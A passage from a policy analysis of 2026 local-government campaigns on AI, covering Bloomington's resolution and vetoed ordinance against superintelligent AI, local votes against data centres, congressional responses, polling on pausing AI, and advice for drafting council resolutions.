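Surprisingly, the mayor's approval line on the city's copy of the June 2026 resolution appears to have been filled in, although AGI is no more a part of city business than Gaza is. She may have decided after two overrides that refusing was pointless, or she may have cared more about AI. In her November statement, she wrote that passing a law "carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle" and did not repeat the argument about the city's proper business. She seems to have accepted a symbolic resolution on AGI but refused to treat a binding measure as if it were symbolic.

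On 2 December the council could try to override the veto, which required six of its nine votes. Seven members had voted for the ordinance, so an override needed no new supporters. No report of one had appeared by 5 December. On the day of the veto, Rollo had told Askins that he was optimistic about agreeing a version that Thomson could sign, and Thomson had offered to keep working on one.

Sydney Zulich, one of the two members absent on 4 November, had already raised a risk that the mayor did not mention. After the 2024 pipeline vote, she said she had hesitated because the resolution might make Bloomington a target for the state legislature, where Republicans held more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses (The B Square Bulletin, *2 change votes, Bloomington city council overrides mayoral veto of anti-pipeline resolution*). She voted for the AGI resolution in June 2026. The ordinance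 would have been an easier target for the legislature than the resolution.

### Mockery and coverage

The ordinance drew far more attention than the resolution had, much of it negative. Five days after the vote, the national conservative website RedState published *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (Smith, 2026), which criticised the ban and pointed out that it covered access through browsers and apps. RedState listed the Democratic Party and the Safe AI Forever Institute among the article's subjects. The institute may have been among those who helped Rollo, though its part in the ordinance is unclear.

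The state's business press and the Russian news site Life.ru also covered the vote. Life.ru's *В американском Блумингтоне вводят запрет искусственного сверхинтеллекта* (2026) explained that the ban would not affect ordinary users of AI tools.

Mockery is a mild form of backlash and does not necessarily hurt a previously unknown campaign. But Bloomington was easier to mock than Vermont's freeze votes, because the city claimed an enforcement power and could not explain how it would use it. The ridicule therefore targeted the part of Rollo's campaign that the mayor also rejected. It could make other councils more reluctant to go as far, but a council that copied only the June resolution would face much less ridicule.

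### Has anyone followed?

Bloomington appears to be the only American city, county or state to have adopted a resolution asking for a halt to AGI or ASI. The only known failed attempt is Rollo's in 2023. There have probably been others, since drafts that die in committee rarely make the news. Rollo's became known because a local site reports on council meetings in detail.

Looser definitions would add a few cases. Hawaii's Senate made a much milder request in 2023, urging Congress to begin discussing the benefits and risks of AI. California and New York have passed binding laws that make the largest AI developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, without a wave of town resolutions first. Far more communities have voted on data centres, which affect local electricity bills and water supplies.

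Almost six months on, no second city has joined Bloomington. The nuclear freeze spread faster at first, but the climate emergency declarations hardly spread in their first eighteen months. Both campaigns eventually had organisers who took a standard text from place to place. Bloomington's council invited other governments to join it, but Rollo does not seem to have had a similar network.

### Has Congress noticed?

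The clerk was told to send the resolution to Indiana's congressional delegation, but there is no public sign that any member of Congress noticed either vote. Bloomington's House representative and both of Indiana's senators are Republicans, and the council is made up of Democrats in a university town, so the three had little to learn from the council's opinion. They might have learned slightly more from a unanimous vote in a town that hopes to profit from AI research, but the resolution put none of that research at risk. The ordinance might have put some of it at risk, but it never took effect.

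Senator Bernie Sanders announced the federal bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026 (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), after Bloomington's resolution and before its ordinance. The council could therefore have influenced the bill, but nothing else suggests that it did. Sanders represents Vermont, and the bill's House sponsor, Greg Casar, represents Texas. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) also defines superintelligence more broadly than Bloomington does, because it includes systems that only match human performance across many tasks.

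It is more likely that Sanders influenced the council than that the council influenced him. In June the council asked for a moratorium on AGI, and two months after Sanders's announcement it voted to ban ASI. But his announcement may not explain the change, because the June resolution already cited the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence.

Of the four levels of effect, Bloomington has reached only the lowest, attention, and that attention has come from reporters rather than national officials. Thomson credited the ordinance with helping to advance a "national conversation", but she was trying to be gracious while vetoing it. The only official position that may have changed is her own. In 2024 she considered resolutions on distant dangers a distraction, but two years later she called the risks of advanced AI serious and offered to help write a law about them.

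## Local votes against data centres

While Bloomington's council debated a kind of AI that does not exist yet, dozens of other American towns voted on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run the AI people already use. The largest use as much electricity as a city. A company can build one only where local zoning rules allow it, and often asks for a tax break as well. Councils and voters can therefore stop a project, and most of their votes this year were binding.

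### The votes of 2026

Port Washington, a Wisconsin city of about 12,000 people, was the first to hold a referendum. In November 2025 the city had approved a $458 million tax district for a $15 billion data centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle. In such a district, the local government spends the extra property tax from a development on infrastructure or incentives for the developer. On 7 April 2026 residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require a referendum before the city creates any new district worth more than about $10 million, according to the City of Port Washington's *Certification of the Board of Canvassers* (2026).

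The Port Washington measure requires a vote on large projects that seek a tax district, including housing schemes. The ballot question did not mention data centres, and a company that asks for no tax district needs no vote, so Common Dreams (2026) overstated the measure by calling it a veto over new data centres. The vote also left the OpenAI and Oracle district untouched, as Gigafact's *Did Port Washington voters stop a $458 million data center project?* (2026) explains.

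Business groups sued in January to keep the question off the ballot. Schulz (2026) reports in *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power* that a county judge refused to block the vote and dismissed the case on 19 October, though the groups may appeal. The residents' group behind the measure had to raise thousands of dollars to defend it in court, a cost that supporters of a symbolic resolution rarely face.

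On 2 June, 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent citywide ban on data centres. Common Dreams called it the first such ban that an American city had passed by ballot initiative.

In Seattle, news broke on 10 April that four companies wanted to build five large data centres, which would have used electricity equal to a third of the city's current demand. More than 98,000 people sent letters asking for a pause, and two of the companies dropped their plans during the campaign. The council then voted 9–0 for a one-year moratorium and a resolution to study the effects of data centres (Common Dreams). Cleveland's council also adopted a moratorium. Its president, Blaine Griffin, said the city needed time to get its zoning rules right, but not so much that it lost investment (Jordan, 2026, *Local Leaders Navigate AI Governance, Infrastructure and Community Conversations*).

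On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, more than half of them in Ohio. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted them by type:

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans | 17 | All passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | All passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | All passed |
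| Approval for particular sites or projects | 6 | All failed |
| Advisory questions opposing data centres | 2 | Both passed |
| Advisory questions supporting data centres | 7 | All failed |
| Extra review of industrial projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

The industry won only in Harwood, where voters rejected a review that would also have covered other industrial developments. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns with outright bans. Bonatesta counts three, probably because Bonatesta treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

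Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. Voters opposed data centres on all nine and on 31 of the 32 others. One worry about the freeze referendums was that people will vote yes on anything when the result has no consequences for them. On data centres, people voted much the same way when they would have to live with the result, including the loss of tax revenue and jobs.

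### What moved the voters

Most people who voted against data centres were worried about their own town. In Monterey Park, the measure's stated purposes were to protect air quality, drinking water and public health and to prevent higher electricity and water rates. Trapnell also lists noise from cooling systems and generators, and the land the buildings take up. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction.

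People often objected to data centres only when they could see them being built. In Avondale, Arizona, one project attracted little interest while officials were reviewing it, then drew packed meetings once construction became visible. This is a problem for campaigns about catastrophic AI risk, which have nothing comparable to show people.

Opposition also crosses party lines. In a University of Massachusetts survey in August, 65 percent of respondents said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats. Few other technology questions would get a majority in both parties, and no one has shown that a moratorium on superintelligence would get one in a local vote.

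The Seattle campaign is the best evidence that data centre votes can express a wider distrust of AI. Speakers at the council meeting talked about surveillance and job losses as well as water, and one organiser, Ben Jones, said residents saw data centres as "the bridge to AI" and were unhappy with AI itself. The reporter who covered the vote for Common Dreams belongs to the campaign, so the article probably gives the most political version of what residents wanted. Even so, the campaigners' proposals for state law include a ban on facial recognition in consumer goods, a fee to replace tax revenue lost to automation, and legal liability for chief executives whose products harm people. None of the proposals in the article deals with an AI system escaping human control.

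Seattle's organisers had built up mailing lists and union contacts before the data centre proposals became public. They held public forums on AI in the autumn and winter, then lobbied for state bills, most of which failed. Of the nine bills on AI and data centres that one council member's office tracked, only one passed. The campaigners now hope to use the moratorium to press for stronger bills in 2027. Binding local votes can therefore strengthen campaigning on AI in general, though so far they have done so around jobs, privacy and cost.

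### How national officials responded

Trump has encouraged data centre construction throughout his second term. In July 2025 he ordered faster federal permits for large projects and told the commerce secretary to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives for them (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). His administration's main concession to opponents has been on who pays for the power.

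| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The Energy Department directs federal electricity regulators to address large users |
| January 2026 | Microsoft promises to pay enough for power to keep its data centres from raising other customers' bills |
| March 2026 | Large AI companies sign the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge; Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill for a national moratorium |
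| 7 April 2026 | Port Washington votes |
| 2 June 2026 | Monterey Park votes |
| June 2026 | A House committee approves the Ratepayer Protection Act 52–0; regulators order six grid operators to propose new rules |
| 16 September 2026 | The House passes the act 417–3 |
| 17 and 30 September 2026 | Democrats block the act in the Senate |
| 3 November 2026 | Voters back limits in 40 of 41 local measures |

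The pledge is voluntary. More than 300 utilities, technology companies and others have signed it, and on 23 July Trump was expected to announce that 23 governors had joined them, according to Rowe's *WATCH LIVE* (2026). The House bill would have turned parts of the pledge into law, but only weakly. It would have required states to consider a standard under which data centres pay the full cost of the power plants and grid upgrades they need, but states could have rejected it. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, said the bill "does nothing to meaningfully address the rising costs" of data centres (Roll Call, *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House*, 2026).

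By MultiState's count, 27 states were already advancing bills to make developers cover energy costs and report their usage, and California, Ohio and Utah had enacted laws stronger than the pledge. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the federal bill would "largely reinforce" this shift (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

The bill then failed because the issue had become so useful to candidates in the coming elections. Its Senate sponsor, Ohio Republican Jon Husted, was running against Sherrod Brown, who called him "the face of data centers". Husted asked for the Senate's unanimous consent, which any one senator can withhold, and Heinrich did. *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Punchbowl News report that Democrats had to choose between blocking a popular proposal and giving Husted a win. Democrats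 denied that politics played a part. Brown won the seat in November.

### Did the local votes cause this?

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their moratorium bill, and the companies made their promises, before anyone in Port Washington had voted, so the referendums cannot explain these first steps. By then councils and residents had been fighting individual projects for more than a year, and those disputes may well have influenced both the bill and the promises. Electricity prices may also have influenced them. In November 2025, after a campaign largely about electricity bills, Georgia's voters had removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's power companies.

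The House vote in September is easier to connect with local opposition, because the people involved described it that way. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the committee behind the bill, said a vote would acknowledge that many members had constituents worried about energy costs. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, thought the bill showed that both parties supported "the momentum that has been building" in states and towns. Republicans in close races had pressed their leaders to bring the bill to the floor, according to *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026).

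But these Republicans were not mainly from places with ballot measures. Roll Call names four in competitive races who backed the bill, from Colorado, Virginia, Michigan and Pennsylvania. None of those states had a local data centre measure on 3 November, though Virginia and Michigan have had many disputes over particular projects. Only Husted fits the pattern of a politician responding to votes at home, since Ohio had 21 measures, and an October poll there found 71 percent in favour of a temporary ban on new data centres. Most members were probably reacting to polls and electricity bills, and would have done so even if no town had held a referendum.

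The November results came too late to influence any of this. Three weeks later, Trump was still insisting that companies build data centres in America, according to *San Diego cities push back on data centers* (Goldwasser, 2026).

### Attempts to override the towns

After Mendocino County banned GM crops, more than a dozen state legislatures barred local governments from regulating seeds. Local data centre rules have not yet met a similar response. MultiState notes that Trump's orders on permits do not override state power over land use, zoning or utilities. The campaign group Food & Water Watch saw his December 2025 order against state AI laws as a threat to local rules, but towns have kept passing such rules. In the House debate, the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, said, "Let locals make the choice".

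State governments are a bigger threat to local rules than Congress is. *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* (Hallas, 2026) reports that a state senator promised a legal challenge after San Marcos removed data centres from its permitted land uses. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) points out that states have overridden local zoning to get housing built, but calls it doubtful that they will do the same for buildings this unpopular. MultiState reports that Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium and that opponents elsewhere then turned to local ballots. Three Maine communities passed their own six-month moratoriums in November.

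### Legal power or the issue?

The House passed a bill about data centre costs five months after the first referendum, while Congress has not visibly reacted to Bloomington's resolution in almost six months. This comparison overstates how much legal power matters, because data centre opponents also had many more towns on their side and a more popular complaint.

The national response suggests that Congress was influenced more by the towns' complaints than by their zoning powers. Councils used those powers to refuse sites for data centres, but electricity rates are mostly a matter for state regulators. Yet the pledge and the House bill are both about rates, and neither helps a town keep a data centre out. If members of Congress had been responding to the towns' use of zoning, they would probably have tried to strengthen those powers or take them away. Instead they focused on rates, which affect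 voters everywhere, including those who live nowhere near a data centre.

This was also a form of co-optation. Representative Gabe Evans, the bill's lead sponsor, argued that America needs the data centres to compete with China and that other customers should not pay for them. Lower bills for those customers might persuade some people to accept the construction that their neighbours voted to stop.

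Legal power probably had more influence on the companies. Common Dreams reported in June that the *Financial Times* had found that local opposition had blocked or stalled projects worth at least $156 billion since 2025, equal to about ten campuses the size of Port Washington's. A company that needs a council's permission has a good reason to offer to pay for its own electricity. The White House was also pressing companies to make that offer, so local refusals were not the only reason they made it.

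The White House's fight against the freeze referendums showed that voters can get a national response on a catastrophic risk without legal power. But almost ten million people had voted for the freeze, and members of Congress knew that some of them might vote on it again. Bloomington's resolution had neither the legal force of the data centre bans nor as many supporters as the freeze.

A town could test how far the anger over data centres extends to AI itself by putting an advisory question about superintelligence on the same ballot as a binding data centre measure. No town appears to have tried this.

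More legal power would not have given Bloomington what it wanted. Wisconsin's business groups warned that with rules like Port Washington's, investment "will go elsewhere". That would satisfy a Monterey Park resident worried about noise and water, but moving the investment to another state would not reduce the risk of extinction. Local bans could slow AI development as a whole only if so many places refused that companies ran out of sites, and companies can also build abroad. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop construction nationwide, but its stated aims are to protect workers, consumers, communities, civil rights and the environment.

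## What transfers from the earlier campaigns to AI risk advocacy

A town can refuse a data centre, but it has no power over superintelligence. For local votes on superintelligence to matter, campaigners need the kind of influence the nuclear freeze campaign had. Senator Sanders made the comparison in September, when he praised Reagan for negotiating a treaty with Gorbachev and said, "I think we can do that again now" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

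### How far the freeze comparison holds

Experts warned of catastrophe in both cases. Those in the freeze campaign mostly worked outside the weapons programme, but many who warn about AI work for the companies building it. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, calls the risk from present models low but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed Sanders's bill.

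In both cases, opponents of a halt have also pointed to a rival power. Reagan said a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Linley Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump resists slowing AI because China might get ahead.

Campaigners can state both the nuclear freeze demand and the AI demand in one sentence, but the AI demand is harder to turn into law because the technology is harder to define. Few people in 1982 argued about what counted as a missile. Bloomington's ordinance covered technology that vastly outperforms any human and can improve itself, while Sanders's bill, as Cappelletti describes it, covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A system could meet one definition but not the other.

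Who pays for the technology matters more. Congress paid for the MX, so either chamber could delay it by refusing the money, as the House did in December 1982. Private companies pay for most AI development, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop them. That takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. At its strongest the freeze campaign had a majority in only one chamber, which was enough to delay a missile but would not be enough to pass such a law.

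Some AI company leaders, however, say they would accept restraint. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who said in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These statements do not commit them to anything until others meet those conditions.

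Nobody has agreed on what to count to verify a halt to AI. Analysts could count Soviet missile silos from satellite images, but Lowenthal and Freedman expected trouble monitoring weapons production, and AI development is more like that production. Inspectors could find the largest data centres from the air and measure the electricity they use, but this would not reveal what the computers were running.

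AI campaigners may also have much less time. The House first voted on a freeze 28 months after Forsberg's *Call*, and the superpowers signed the INF Treaty more than seven and a half years after it. On the same schedule, counting from Bloomington's resolution in June 2026, a House vote would come in October 2028 and a treaty in February 2034. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that many in the industry privately fear that superhuman systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they are right, the treaty would come too late.

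### Federal limits on state and local rules

The federal government had no need to stop towns from regulating missiles, but it is considering limits on state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group said that this did too little (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

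In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At the end of October, Congress had still passed no federal AI law (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

Both drafts would take power from the states and put new duties on developers, much as Congress did when it replaced Vermont's labelling law. The word "development" in the House draft could matter to cities, because Bloomington's ordinance covered only distribution and deployment, and a city's lawyer might argue that a similar law would survive.

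Few voters want to bar states from regulating AI. In a June survey for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 16 percent favored a bar, 50 percent would let states regulate until Congress acts, and 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, conducted early this year, 52 percent said the federal government should take the lead and 15 percent said the states should. A local resolution that asks Congress to act, and not to override the states until it does, would match both results.

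### What voters say about pausing AI

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. A late September AP-NORC poll, which Ortutay and Linley Sanders describe, found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though a professor at the university noted that people worried much more about other people using AI to do harm. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, found that 58 percent of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

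Support for a ban depends heavily on what else is on offer, as two polls show:

| Pollster | Restraint offered | Alternative | Chose restraint | Chose alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
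| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | Opposing the proposal | 68% | 25% |

Support for the temporary ban fell by 42 points when people could choose safety standards instead. In 1982 Senators Jackson and Warner offered a similar alternative, a "freeze" that would come only after arms reductions, and the House narrowly chose that approach. Members of Congress who want to avoid a moratorium on AI can now offer standards, which voters prefer.

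These two polls have weaknesses. The AI Policy Institute recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, and Data for Progress is a progressive firm. The AP-NORC poll used a random sample and is more reliable, but its question was about speed, not a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The freeze gives a rough idea of how far support for an AI proposal might fall during a campaign. Among people with an opinion, about 78 percent backed the freeze in polls, but only 58 percent voted for it in the referendums, a drop of 20 points. The Data for Progress proposal polled at 73 percent among people with an opinion, so an equal drop would leave it with about 53 percent. Nobody has tested whether support for AI proposals would fall this much, and the freeze did better in some states than in others. Still, a campaign with a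 two-to-one lead in the polls should prepare for a close vote.

A conditional demand was more popular than a ban. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and the parties differed by one point. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so 82 percent is probably too high. The small gap between the parties is more useful to campaigners than the overall figure.

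AI also has not yet become one party's issue. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, and around four in ten adults trusted neither party to handle it.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before release. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, says violators could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty".

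The Kennedy-Hatfield resolution asked the president to negotiate a halt that would apply to both superpowers. Sanders's bill would stop American companies first and make it national policy to seek agreements that stop everyone else. The bill is therefore more open to the objection that China would continue, although Sanders says that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require cooperation with China.

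The bill had little chance of passing this year. Cappelletti wrote that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. It also competes for attention with dozens of other AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. A council resolution that endorses the bill by number this month could soon be out of date.

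Kennedy's co-author, Hatfield, was a Republican, while Sanders and Casar are both on the left. Sanders has looked for allies outside the left, and in September he attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. One conservative sponsor would probably help the bill more than several additional progressive ones.

In 1982 the Vermont votes came just before the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution and gave reporters a reason to cover it. The 2026 bill arrived with the support of only one town. *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement*, published by Truthout, says some politicians were "a bit too eager" and took the freeze to Congress before the public had fully mobilised. On AI, politicians are further ahead of local campaigners than they were on the freeze. Local votes could still show how much support the bill has, but they can no longer be credited with putting the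 subject on the agenda.

### What other comparisons have found

*Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI protests with earlier campaigns against technologies. It argues that nuclear weapons and fossil fuels, which governments have sometimes restrained, are better comparisons for advanced AI than electricity and the telephone. Its reason is that individual tinkerers developed electricity and the telephone, while a few large companies are developing advanced AI amid a rivalry between states. The essay is responding to Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, who wrote that for general-purpose technologies "proliferation is the default".

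The essay estimates that protest raised the chance of Reagan's "move towards a 'nuclear freeze'" by 20 to 40 percentage points, of the later treaties by 5 to 15 points, and of Europe's moratorium on new GM crops by 30 to 50 points. The writer spent only a few hours on each case and discloses having taken part in AI protests.

Some of the estimates look too high. Reagan never moved towards a freeze, and he had offered strategic arms talks before Vermont voted. The essay also credits Extinction Rebellion with bringing forward Britain's net-zero target, but ministers had asked for advice on the target two weeks before the group launched in London. The range for Reagan is more plausible as an estimate of how much protest hurried him into negotiations, but it would still cover all protest, not just local votes.

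Readers of the essay raised two objections that matter for AI. One argued that no earlier movement had faced companies prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The writer replied that the energy industry also had a lot at stake, since extending the lives of Germany's nuclear plants had promised about €73 billion in extra profit. Another reader pointed out that people had used nuclear weapons and GM crops before anyone restricted them, while AGI might have to be stopped before anyone uses it.

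The essay's closest example of stopping something early is a Harvard experiment on cooling the planet with reflective particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, objected to a test flight in Sweden, and the university's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later. A handful of organisations achieved this with a letter, but a university is easier to embarrass than a company that has invested billions.

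AI advocacy groups seem to have said little about local resolutions. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, encourages its volunteers to meet national politicians. In *Existential AI Safety Needs an Effective Social Movement*, a volunteer with no previous advocacy experience describes how experienced members join newcomers at their first meeting. The volunteer adds that the chapter was still working out how to track which of its actions worked.

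### The case for resolutions and the replies to it

A council can pass a resolution in an evening, so opponents can argue that a legislator learns little from it. Campaigners can answer this by putting in more effort themselves. A representative learns more from hearing that a thousand residents signed a petition than from hearing only that nine councillors agreed.

Resolutions can also educate the public. Nelson's volunteers and Kehler's group both found that a vote gave them a reason to talk to strangers. The public needs less persuading that AI is dangerous, because about eight in ten adults already say it is very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People could use more help choosing between standards, a pause and a ban. A referendum might provide that help, but a council debate in front of thirty people will not provide much.

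Amateurs can also take part, since speaking for three minutes at a council meeting is less daunting than visiting a congressional office. But the state legislators whom Gollob and Leckrone surveyed thought meeting members of Congress was far more effective than sending memorials. Volunteers willing to do only one would probably accomplish more by visiting the office.

Finally, a local campaign can find allies, most obviously among opponents of data centres. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent in the AI Policy Institute survey when the alternative was a data centre whose AI had to meet safety rules, so some of the opposition may be to AI rather than to the data centres themselves. But the rules also included job protections such as retraining, so the survey cannot distinguish people who fear extinction from people who fear unemployment. Seattle's organisers wanted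 action on jobs and surveillance, and a resolution that mentioned only extinction might not interest them.

### The case against and the replies to it

Campaigning for a resolution takes time that activists could spend on lobbying. This matters most for the few who already know how to lobby, who should probably leave resolutions to others. Many volunteers would not have spent that time lobbying anyway, and a resolution campaign can prepare them for it, as the freeze campaign did when it built its lobbying network out of local groups.

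Ridicule is a smaller problem than it looks. In Bloomington, most of the mockery followed the unenforceable ban, while the earlier resolution passed quietly. Campaigners can avoid much of it by not claiming powers they lack.

A more serious danger is that opponents could label AI safety a left-wing cause. Councils in liberal college towns are the most likely to vote first, and the best-known bill comes from Sanders. Reform's councils in Britain showed how easily a new majority can scrap a declaration it associates with its opponents. But Republican voters do not yet see AI this way, since 63 percent of them backed the Sanders-Casar proposal in the Data for Progress poll. To keep that support, campaigners need to win somewhere conservative early on.

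Local action could also encourage Congress to preempt it, as Vermont's labelling law did. But a symbolic resolution contains no rule for Congress to override, and it can even oppose preemption. The current preemption drafts appeared without any wave of local votes on superintelligence.

The hardest objection to answer is that a vote may give people a false sense of progress. The Bloomington council voted a second time five months after its first vote, and neither vote produced any visible response from Congress. No study has measured whether people become more or less active after winning a symbolic vote. The best reply is practical and depends on what organisers do after the vote.

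### Choices for anyone drafting a resolution

A demand that also applies to China should win more votes than one that applies only to the United States. The nuclear freeze, which was mutual, nearly passed the House on its first vote. The congressional resolutions matching Back from the Brink, most of whose demands the United States could meet alone, have far fewer supporters. This evidence is only suggestive because the two campaigns differ in many other ways. Hassabis and Amodei have also made their support for restraint conditional on restraint by other countries.

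A demand that both sides act lets officials support the goal while doing nothing until the other side agrees. Members of the House used the freeze this way when they voted for the MX missile. A council could guard against this by adding to its resolution one step the government can take alone, such as proposing talks on verification by a stated date. This suggestion rests on judgement, since the freeze campaign never tried it.

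A short text might read: "We ask Congress and the president to seek a verifiable agreement with China and other countries that nobody will build artificial superintelligence until its developers can show that people will control it, and to propose talks within six months." It uses the condition that 82 percent of voters accepted and does not name a bill.

For superintelligence, a symbolic resolution is a better choice than a binding one, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Vermont's labelling law influenced food companies because they sold products in Vermont, and towns have stopped data centres because they control land. No town has comparable power over a system that someone trains in another state, and Bloomington's attempt to write a ban ended in a veto. Councils could pass binding rules on things they do control, including which AI products their offices buy, but nobody has tried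 this to influence national policy on catastrophic risk.

The theory of costly signals suggests starting in places where a vote would surprise the local member of Congress. The evidence for this is thin, mainly Gause's study of protests and the example of Murkowski and the PATRIOT Act. Campaigns could also sensibly target members who are writing the law. Trahan represents part of Massachusetts, where the freeze won its first ballots, and Obernolte is a Republican whose constituents might surprise people by asking for limits.

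Holding votes on the same day is better supported. The freeze made national news when about 160 Vermont towns backed it on one day, but not a year earlier, when sixteen towns did, though fear of war had also grown in between. Vermont's next town meetings fall on 2 March 2027. Congress would learn little from votes there, since Sanders represents the state, but reporters would notice several dozen on one day more easily than the same number spread over a year.

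No case shows that a factual error ruined a resolution. Vermont's towns passed claims about the health risks of GM food that went well beyond the evidence, and the campaign still contributed to a law. The argument for accuracy therefore rests on judgement and honesty. AI campaigners have particular reason to be accurate, because the companies employ people who can spot a mistake immediately, and misquoting experts would undermine a campaign that relies on their authority. A recital about Hubinger should include both the estimate for the next decade and the view that present models pose little risk. Five short recitals checked against the original documents are better than eighteen taken from headlines.

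After a resolution passes, organisers should keep the names of everyone who helped and ask them to call legislators when a committee schedules a vote on AI. Some experimental evidence supports this, though none of it concerns resolutions. Telephone calls from constituents influenced how Michigan legislators voted on an anti-bullying bill, and New Mexico legislators used information about district opinion when they were about to vote. Mailing a certified copy of the resolution months before Congress takes up a bill will probably achieve little.

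Advocates should ask for a meeting at the member's district office and bring a councillor who voted yes, ideally one from the member's own party. They should make a specific request, such as a vote against a preemption clause or co-sponsorship of a bill. The freeze campaign asked Reagan for a meeting after its referendums and got a form letter, so starting with the local representative is more realistic.

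Before the first vote, organisers should write down what their member of Congress has already said about AI. Without that record, they would have no way of telling whether the resolutions had any effect on the member. If the member's position hasn't changed after a year and several local wins, organisers can move their volunteers to something else, though the length of the trial is a matter of judgement.
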